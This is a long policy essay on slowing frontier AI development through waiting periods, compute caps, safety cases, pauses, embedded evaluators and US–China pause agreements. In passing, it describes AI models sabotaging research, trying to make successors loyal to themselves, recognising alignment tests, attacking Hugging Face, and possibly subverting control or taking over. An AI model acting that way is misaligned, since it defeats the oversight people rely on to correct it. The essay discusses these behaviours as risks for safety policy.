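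Waiting periods have some advantages besides the time they buy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier for research. The public would then usually get a model before its developer could use it for research, which would give outsiders some of the warning they now miss. The rule would also delay any attempt by a misaligned model to sabotage the research or train its successor to share its goals.

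The rule also slows research more when takeoff is fast. If each new model doubled the speed of research, a company that was one model behind would lose half of every waiting period instead of a fifth. People who doubt that AI will improve itself quickly therefore have less reason to object, because they should expect the rule to slow research very little.

### Why delaying one training run buys so little

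In Lifland's model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. He still thinks the pretraining delay matters less than the 14-day wait would if Anthropic kept it up throughout takeoff.

A company recovers most of a six-week delay to a training run because its algorithms keep improving in the meantime. Suppose it postpones a run from 1 March to mid-April. Its researchers keep experimenting, and may even be able to run more experiments on the chips set aside for the run. When the run starts, it uses the improvements made during those six weeks, so the model arrives late but is better than the one that would have arrived on time.

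The company loses six weeks of the new model's help, but only once, while a waiting period causes a smaller loss with every model.

In the meantime, the unused discoveries pile up. Lifland calls this a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a burst of progress when training resumes. Someone could also steal the discoveries and use them in a training run that nobody has delayed.

Anthropic's delay may still be worthwhile because of the work it allows. If the company uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, that safeguard will be ready sooner, even though the delay itself has barely postponed artificial general intelligence.

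### Caps on computing power

A cap on research computing power slows both parts of the process. The company can train less, and its researchers can test fewer ideas.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to log every job their chips run, sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, and publish the totals. In their example, a company spends 66 per cent of its computing power on capabilities, counting the customer data it trains on, and 19 per cent on serving customers. Under a cap that left 20 per cent for capabilities, the share for serving customers might rise to 51 per cent, and the shares for safety research and misuse monitoring would also grow.

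The effect on research depends on how much chips and researchers matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which

rate of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

If a company cuts the share of its computing power that goes to research from 66 to 15 per cent and its research labour stays the same, the rate of progress falls to (15/66)^0.45, or about 51 per cent of what it was. But AI systems that do research run on the same chips. If they did all the research and their number fell in proportion to the computing power, the rate would fall to about 23 per cent. A cap should therefore slow progress more as AI takes over more of the work.

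Tadepalli also disputes METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for 80 per cent of Anthropic's acceleration. A company whose researchers get faster has a strong reason to give them more chips, and Tadepalli calculates that accounting for those extra chips reduces AI's share to less than half. If so, restricting computing power for research would limit one of the main causes of the speed-up.

Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They describe the estimate as rough, aren't very confident in any detail of the plan, and think a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the extra year to put a more lasting policy in place.

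Nearly all these estimates of delay come from the AI Futures Project, whose August model badly missed the recent acceleration. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, a 2025 paper, offers a partial check using a different model, in which halving the growth of computing power for experiments and training also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. That supports the idea that limiting computing power is an effective way to slow AI. But the result assumes that AI can't set off a runaway improvement in software alone, the danger that most worries supporters of a cap.

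A percentage cap also weakens as companies buy more chips. If a company's total computing power doubled every year (a rate made up for illustration), after a little over two years 15 per cent of it would equal 66 per cent of today's total. To avoid this, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests a fixed limit, such as a tenth of what companies spend on computing power at the end of 2026.

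The easiest way to cheat would be to label capabilities research as safety research, and many projects are both. A longer version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), lists other tricks, such as renting chips outside the company. Dean and Larsen think their basic method would not withstand serious attempts to cheat, but that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 per cent. If a company hid 6 per cent of its total computing power, a 15 per cent cap would in practice be a 21 per cent cap.

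The AI Futures Project would address mislabelled research by making companies publish it. Under its earlier proposal, at least 70 per cent of computing power would serve customers and 25 per cent would go to safety research, with nearly all the code and results made public. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then be sharing its discoveries with rivals. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the company's best systems, because publication would reveal how those systems work.

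A constant compute cap slows a takeoff immediately, but most of the delay comes while models are still relatively weak. A waiting period has more effect later, when each new model would otherwise speed up research a lot. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean rate caps as similarly good or slightly better, and would combine the two if politics allowed.

### Blocking models until their safety is shown

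A more selective approach lets development continue until a particular model looks dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) described an early version. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause some research and notify other developers, who would also pause related work. They would study what the model could do, add precautions, and resume once it met agreed safety thresholds.

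Current proposals would require the company to present a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that the model won't cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, the company would have to stop until it had dealt with their objections. Amodei favours something like this, with the power to block models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

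The best argument for safety cases is that speed is only a rough proxy for danger. Suppose a company catches its model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. A cap would let the model keep running on fewer chips, but a regulator who judged safety directly could take it out of use. Companies would also have a reason to choose slower but easier-to-monitor designs, since these would help win approval. And the delays would come late in a takeoff, when mistakes are most dangerous and AI is most useful for safety research.

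The AI Futures Project made this case itself in the summer, when it called a limit on total risk its best guess at the ideal system. It gave an illustration in which takeoff at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation reduces this to about 40 per cent. With three frontier companies, each could then create a risk of roughly 1 per cent a month. Three companies at that limit for 17 months would together reach

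1 − 0.99⁵¹ ≈ 40 per cent.

The project admits that this is an enormous risk to allow. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.

Westover, writing for the same project in November, argues that safety cases are the wrong tool for now. His strongest point is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on their own judgement while companies pressed them to approve models, and dangerous development might go ahead with official approval.

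He also thinks that blocking would come too late. Waiting until the last moment leaves little room for error, and blocking may work less well than expected. By the time a regulator blocks a model, the recipe for it already exists, and someone else can steal it. The system could also make companies less open, because they would have less reason to release models or run tests in which a model might misbehave.

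Recent experience mostly supports Westover, since Claude could often recognise Anthropic's alignment tests and OpenAI's staff carried on after the June alert. But OpenAI held back its largest training run after the attack on Hugging Face, which shows that a company can apply such a rule when the danger is obvious.

Lifland and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. Lifland supports Amodei's risk assessments and agrees that the government should be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the risks of their own work. But he objects to making this the main way to slow development. A regulator can enforce a cap without knowing how dangerous a model is, which is a large advantage while the tests for danger are poor. As the tests improve, a cap will become more wasteful because it slows safe and dangerous work equally.

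### A full pause

The AI Futures Project's simplest proposal is a temporary pause, during which companies couldn't train new models and would have to spend all their computing power on serving customers with existing ones. A company could generate a stock of training data before the pause, and its staff could go on finding cheaper ways to run the existing models during it.

A pause gains roughly as much time as it lasts. The project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States paused alone, so a national pause might gain a year at most. An international agreement could gain years or possibly decades.

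Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would want development to resume as slowly as the competition allowed.

Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks a single company could pause its capability research on its own terms, move its staff to alignment and products, and resume if no other company followed. This would limit the company's potential losses and show competitors an actual halt instead of a promise. The pause would gain little time if competitors carried on.

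Pauses are also hard to time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that nobody can predict exactly when extra time will be most valuable, and that a pause taken too early might not add any time then. Its author prefers adjustable measures, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate. Someone still has to decide how strict these should be. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks keeping AI under human control requires a cap on the rate of progress, but doesn't know a good way to set one.

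### Which gaps the delays could close

The table shows how much extra time different kinds of safety work would require if they started immediately and the warning period were 14 months, in line with the November forecasts.

| Safety work | Time needed | Shortfall | What could cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing a known fault, as Anthropic did with blackmail | 4–6 months | None | No delay needed |
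| The slower near-term interpretability projects | Up to 18 months | Up to 4 months | A 60 to 90 day waiting period, probably |
| Alignment research that needs Amodei's extra year or two | 26–38 months | 12–24 months | A 15 per cent cap, at the low end only |
| Detailed rules like the EU's for high-risk AI | About 42 months | About 28 months | An international agreement |

Slowing down for the many years Lifland considers necessary would also require an international agreement. Anthropic's present commitments would close a gap in the table only if it were shorter than a month.

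The table overstates the benefit of the shorter delays, because some faults will appear only in later models, so nobody can start work on them now. For the single safety team in the ten-step example, a waiting period of two and a half months reduces the final lag from 20 months to just under 17, so the faults still arrive faster than the team can deal with them.

A waiting period can also give people time to study a model before it helps build another. Two weeks is enough for a short inspection like METR's six days at OpenAI. But a 14-day wait would be too short for a fault like the one at OpenAI that took seven weeks to act on, while a 60-day wait would be long enough.

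Companies could also finish safety work sooner by giving it more computing power. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that takes this power from serving customers and leaves capability research alone. In the model, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before, but the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the danger was lower to begin with. Cutting capability research as well improves these results by less than one percentage point. The figures depend on assumptions about how much safety research can achieve, and they apply within the limits Gan sets on lost services and delay.

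### What delay could cost

Delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If better models would lead to cures, some people will die because those models came a year late, and this is true however high the risk from AI is.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, fears that humanity would lose the benefits for good. On this argument, AI advances quickly because investors keep putting in more money, and a pause would frighten them away. Progress would then depend on slow improvements in chips, and people might never build superintelligence. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, replies that people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable, and that regulating too much would do far less harm than regulating too little.

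The objection about investors is much stronger against a long pause than against a cap or a waiting period. Under a cap, companies would have more computing power for their customers, so they could sell more access to today's models. People would still get the benefits of better models, but later.

Rivals could use a slowdown to catch up. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks it would be a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position, but is more open to adjusting the pace. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers that America's main advantage over China is having about nine times as much computing power, which slower research wouldn't remove. Some Chinese progress also comes from copying American models, so slowing American progress would slow China too.

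The remaining objection is that progress will jump when the restriction ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training would cause such a jump only if the limit ended suddenly or somebody evaded it, and if AI could also catch up most of the way to where it would have been without the limit.

A delayed training run meets the second condition almost perfectly, since the better algorithms are already available. When a waiting period ends, the company has a finished model it can use the same day. A cap leaves fewer unused discoveries because it slows the research that produces them, but the company could move its chips back to research very quickly once the cap is lifted. A regulator could prevent most of the jump by raising the cap a few percentage points at a time.

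## Making restraint hold across companies and countries

A cap on research computing power would provide far more time than a two-week wait, but a company is unlikely to accept a cap unless it believes its rivals are holding back too.

AI companies and governments can rely on one another's promises of restraint only if there is a measurable limit, a way to check it and a penalty for breaking it. Suppose two villages share a lake and agree to catch fewer fish. If they don't set a limit in tonnes, nobody can say who has broken the agreement. If nobody weighs the catch, each village will suspect the other. If cheating carries no penalty, a village will probably cheat in a bad year.

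### The September promises

Amodei published his call to slow AI development on 12 September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk of xAI soon agreed. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that this followed the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, who warned that AI threatened humanity. Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. But the three men didn't agree on what pace would be too fast.

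OpenAI's experience in August shows why it matters to measure restraint in numbers. On 7 August the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research systems because early evidence suggested the model might be dangerously good at hacking. According to 凤凰网's *AI越强，OpenAI和Anthropic为什么反而想踩刹车？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent over the next week. The amount going to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the cut. These figures imply that OpenAI's total fell by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI slowed its riskiest model, as it intended, but a rival that wanted OpenAI as a whole to slow down would have gained very little.

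The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. (President Trump signed an order the same day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

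1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

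Three of the layers check the first, which is more than companies had previously promised together. But the companies design the controls themselves, and the accord doesn't restrict how capable a model may become or how quickly. It is also voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories will meet regularly to develop standards, and the text allows that governments may eventually turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished.

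### Embedded evaluators

Outsiders used to test a model mainly when it was finished, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do serious harm inside the company before then. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, happened during development. The risk also depends on company practices that a test of the finished model can't show, such as whether monitors cover every use of a model.

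Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. METR has six people in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can still make them redact some sensitive findings.

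OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR and Apollo Research. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert attempts to align or control them. The team will ask whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can bring it out, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has restricted what the team can see but agreed to let it publish the conditions and limits of its work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but points out that they have less than the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

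These arrangements improve the checking, but the evaluators have almost no limits to check. METR's team could perhaps confirm that Anthropic keeps new models out of its research for 14 days, but it can't conclude that Anthropic has broken a promise by moving too fast, because Anthropic hasn't promised to stay below any particular speed. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that the scheme may achieve little if findings don't influence companies' decisions.

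Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doubts that evaluators can stay independent without government backing. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He thinks a closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much to apply for them eventually.

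Part of this objection doesn't apply to METR, which depends on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. AI companies do give it access to models, including free use for its own research. In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before. This doesn't prove METR's independence, because Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public and the finding may have pleased as many investors as it worried. Evaluators' independence will be better tested when they recommend a delay that the company doesn't want.

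### A common measure of progress

A speed limit on AI development needs a unit of measurement. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a standard for the whole industry, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, while a better model might give it one in eight, a perplexity of 8. Researchers often use the logarithm of this figure, which they call pretraining loss.

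OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such measurements for successive generations of their models. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, considers pretraining loss a durable measure because it has kept tracking progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. But it can miss large differences in capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining.

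A company under a perplexity limit could therefore keep improving its models by other means. Anthropic fears that such a limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and to use the waiting time to find better ways to train. On 8 December AFP's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reported that the two companies disagreed about which unit to use and at what point to slow down.

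None of the arrangements made in the autumn yet limits how fast the industry may improve its models.

| Arrangement | Measurable limit | Way to check it | Cost of breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September endorsements | None | None | Embarrassment |
| White House accord | None on capability or speed | Outside auditors and a board committee | Embarrassment, and perhaps a law later |
| Embedded evaluators | None of their own | Access on the company's terms | A critical report, possibly redacted |
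| Published progress data | No agreed unit or threshold | Each company's own figures | None |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | Embedded evaluators, potentially | Embarrassment |

The only number in the table comes from an experiment that Anthropic can end whenever it likes.

### Antitrust law, Washington and Wall Street

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading AI companies agreed to delay releasing better models, their customers would have to make do with worse ones, and a court might see little difference between that agreement and a cartel that restricts output. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, reports that competition specialists in the United States worry about this.

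Concern for safety may not be a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

Altman said in September that OpenAI needn't wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety. Amodei thinks some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. They may both be right. Any company can slow down on its own, and competitors can usually develop a safety test together. An agreement to limit how fast everyone improves their products carries much more legal risk. A law would largely solve the problem, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than making a deal with one another.

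The present administration doesn't seem eager to pass such a law. It has encouraged the companies to police themselves, and it doesn't want the United States to lose its lead over China. Its position could change after a serious accident, and the accord's mention of future laws would make that change less awkward.

Investors are another obstacle to restraint. In early November Anthropic was planning to go public later that month, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever. Basu reports that a leaked prospectus described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Shareholders who pay that much will expect fast growth. Altman postponed OpenAI's listing until the company could "make confident safety decisions", but OpenAI was reportedly also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who will want a return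 too.

However, a stock market listing could help with the checking. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important risks and can face lawsuits and fines for misleading investors. Anthropic admitted in such a filing that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A false statement there would cost the company much more than one in a blog post.

### How far China is behind

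There is no agreed measurement of the American lead. People in the field generally put open models, the best of which are Chinese, three to six months behind the models that attacked Hugging Face. The AI Futures Project assumes a lead of four to eight months. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power as China.

A country six months behind might still need longer than six months to catch up with a leader that stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains why. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries. As it closes in on a leader that has stopped, it has less left to copy. If u is the ratio of copying to original research when the leader stops, and both countries had been moving at the same steady speed, then

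catch-up time ÷ lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u.

If copying supplies about four times as much progress as original research, closing a lead takes twice as long as the lead itself. A six-month lead would then take 12 months to close, in line with the AI Futures Project's estimate for China. But nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress comes from copying. If catching up takes 12 months, copying supplies 58 per cent of the follower's progress if the true lead is eight months, and 94 per cent if it is four.

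Gan's calculations also suggest that some domestic rules could backfire if China kept racing. In a scenario where a race between the United States and China has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, requiring American researchers to use older models raises the chance to 87 per cent, and a monthly ceiling on risk raises it to 97 per cent. Both rules slow the leader mostly near the end, when models are most dangerous, giving a less careful follower time to catch up. A compute cap with extra safety research lowers the chance to 41 per cent, mainly because of the research but partly because the delay comes earlier.

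The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI incidents. The White House announced steps towards an incident hotline while hosting a Chinese state visit in September, and Amodei welcomed those steps in November. A hotline could stop either government from mistaking a runaway AI system for an attack by the other, but it wouldn't restrain anyone's research.

Amodei ranks possible agreements with China by difficulty. He thinks the easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require each country to test models before release, perhaps through an international standards body. He considers a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still, but thinks each side would give up little strategic advantage by accepting it. He compares such a limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles. Inspectors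 could check those treaties by counting missiles, but nobody has yet agreed on what they would count in AI.

### How long an agreement could last

Gan asks how long two countries would keep to an agreement to pause. The model begins with computing power, which doubles every six months. Capability runs from 0, where AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. It improves at the rate

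speed = φ(F) × (research computing power)^½,

where F is capability and φ(F) measures how much a model of that capability helps with research. At full speed the journey from 0 to 1 takes 18 months, and the second half of it takes only the last three.

Safety research meanwhile builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces the danger at every later stage:

danger per month = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

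Here h(F) is the danger of having such a model in use, and k(F) × speed is the danger of moving on to models that nobody understands yet. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the danger at each later level to about 36 per cent of what it would have been.

A joint pause is valuable in this model because capability stops growing while safety knowledge continues to grow. If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance of a catastrophe falls from 80 to 27 per cent. If they pause for 24 months, it falls to 7 per cent. These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other's AI. If it doesn't, a 24-month pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 79 per cent.

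Both countries keep buying chips during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more computing power to do it with. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader in secret. Two years later it would need 5.7 months, even though neither country's models have improved. The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a country that cheats.

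In Gan's numerical example, cooperating is worth 2.5 to each country and racing is worth 1.0. A country that cheats successfully gets 3.2, but if inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts its programme and the cheat gets only 1.0. If p is the chance of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay when

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5,

which requires p to be at least 32 per cent. Inspectors who have less time must work more intensively to reach that figure, and each country pays for the extra work. Both will walk away once inspection uses up everything they gain by not racing.

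| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to overtake | Cost of inspection to each country | Value of cooperating after that cost | Better than racing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 | No |

Cooperation stops being worthwhile after month 18.9. If inspection cost half as much, cooperation would last until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the countries would never agree. Cooperation would last until month 25.5 if the follower also promised to do as much safety research as the leader and inspectors confirmed that it was doing so, because that would make the pause safer and more valuable. If each country needed two months to restart its programme after discovering a cheat, the agreement would last less than 11 months.

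These dates depend on values that Gan chose for illustration, and he says no evidence guides some of them. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the same simulation, a leader that waited out the full 36 months would fall behind for a while but still finish first. Even when cheating leaves a country worse off on average, an attempt would succeed 68 per cent of the time, and a government might find that risk too high. Both countries racing also remains a stable outcome of the game, so a workable agreement might never be reached.

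The more reliable finding is that time to respond shrinks as computing power grows, which happens in all of Gan's variations that leave any time to respond. Negotiators could tighten inspections as a pause went on, or schedule an earlier restart. They could also limit new chips, because in this model the time to respond would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing.

An agreement between closely matched rivals would be more fragile. A follower with as much computing power as the leader could erase a six-month lead in 4.4 months. The two countries would never start cooperating at Gan's standard inspection cost. If China is catching up in computing power, the United States may find it easier to make an agreement now than in a few years.

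### Building the brakes

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives the personal views of Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic. He thinks safe development depends on progress in safety research, on the ability to judge how dangerous the next step is, and on "capability restraint", the ability to hold back when that step is too dangerous. Even if AI systems do most of the safety research, it still matters how much time they get.

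Some people accept that humanity might need a long slowdown to survive but oppose any attempt to make one possible. Carlsmith says that, in effect, they plan to die if a slowdown proves necessary. He wants societies to "build the brakes" so that they can slow down if the evidence becomes more worrying. Someone who thinks AI is probably safe could also support this as a precaution.

Carlsmith thinks chips are the best place to apply restraints, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Algorithms are much harder to control, because a researcher can think of a way to halve the computing power a model needs without any inspector noticing. As algorithms improve, any chips that inspectors have missed become more dangerous. Suppose inspectors miss 2 per cent of the world's chips and algorithms become three times as efficient each year (both figures are invented).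 After three years, the hidden chips could do as much as 54 per cent of the world's chips can do today.

Gan's timeline depends on the growth of computing power, which a limit on chips could stop. Better algorithms add a second timeline that such a limit wouldn't stop.

Carlsmith also separates "red-lighting" (stopping all further progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). Red-lighting is simpler to organise, because green-lighting requires a shared institution that can evaluate each country's models, and its evaluators might need to see the algorithms that each country most wants to keep secret. Countries could agree to stop first and work out the approvals later, but they may have little time to do so if the halt starts to fail.

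He takes the dangers of restraint seriously:

- An international regime could concentrate power in the few governments and companies that it allows to continue.
- Democracies could give up ground to authoritarian states.
- A badly designed slowdown could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer.
- Discoveries could pile up during the slowdown and then reach a society that hasn't had time to adapt.

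Reducing one danger can increase another. If countries brought all advanced AI development into a single project, for instance, inspectors would have less to watch, but whoever ran the project would have enormous power. Carlsmith still thinks people should try hard to make restraint possible. He is more optimistic about domestic regulation than about international agreements, though he isn't very optimistic about either.

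### Who should set the pace

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but doesn't think he should decide how fast AI develops. Anthropic is ahead in the race, and Karpf argues that all of its proposals benefit the company and that it will revise any that get in its way. He notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the company's listing. In his view, Amodei wants the government to make every company do what Anthropic already does, which would give Anthropic an advantage.

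Others doubt that the companies are sincere. In June, Anthropic proposed exploring a coordinated slowdown with governments and rivals. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reported that sceptics saw warnings like Anthropic's as a possible business strategy. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accused the big AI companies of joining a "hype train".

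A proposal can serve a company's interests and still be good policy. Embedded evaluators would probably make any AI company easier to oversee, whoever proposed them first. But the company shouldn't choose the number in a speed limit, because the safest number may be one it can't accept. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself, while its chief executive recommends 60 to 90 for everyone, which suggests how large a gap competition can create between the safest number and the one a company will accept.

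Amodei now accepts much of this, since he wants the government to be able to block dangerous models. The law he outlined in November is the first of these arrangements that could provide everything the villages needed. The waiting period would be the limit, licensed testers and embedded evaluators would do the checking, and a company that failed could lose the use of its model. The limit is the weakest part, because a company could still improve its models in steps too small to trigger the waiting period. An American law also couldn't slow a Chinese developer outside its reach.

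Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime researchers on AI risk, want governments to go further. Since 2025 they have called for an international treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence, put large collections of chips under supervision, and ban research into more efficient algorithms. The research ban directly addresses Carlsmith's hardest problem, but governments would have to police ideas as well as hardware.

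Amodei opposes a halt partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. Gan's model gives his fear some support if one country stops alone, but much less if both countries stop and can check on each other.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Gan summarises, describes how such checks might work. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause AI development in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited facilities. This five-year pause is more than three times as long as the countries in Gan's analysis could sustain with standard inspections, so Plan A would need much cheaper inspection, verified safety research or a limit on new chips.

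It would also need to start earlier. The project's own forecasters now see roughly even odds that AI will pass that level before 2028, at least a year before the two countries would sign.
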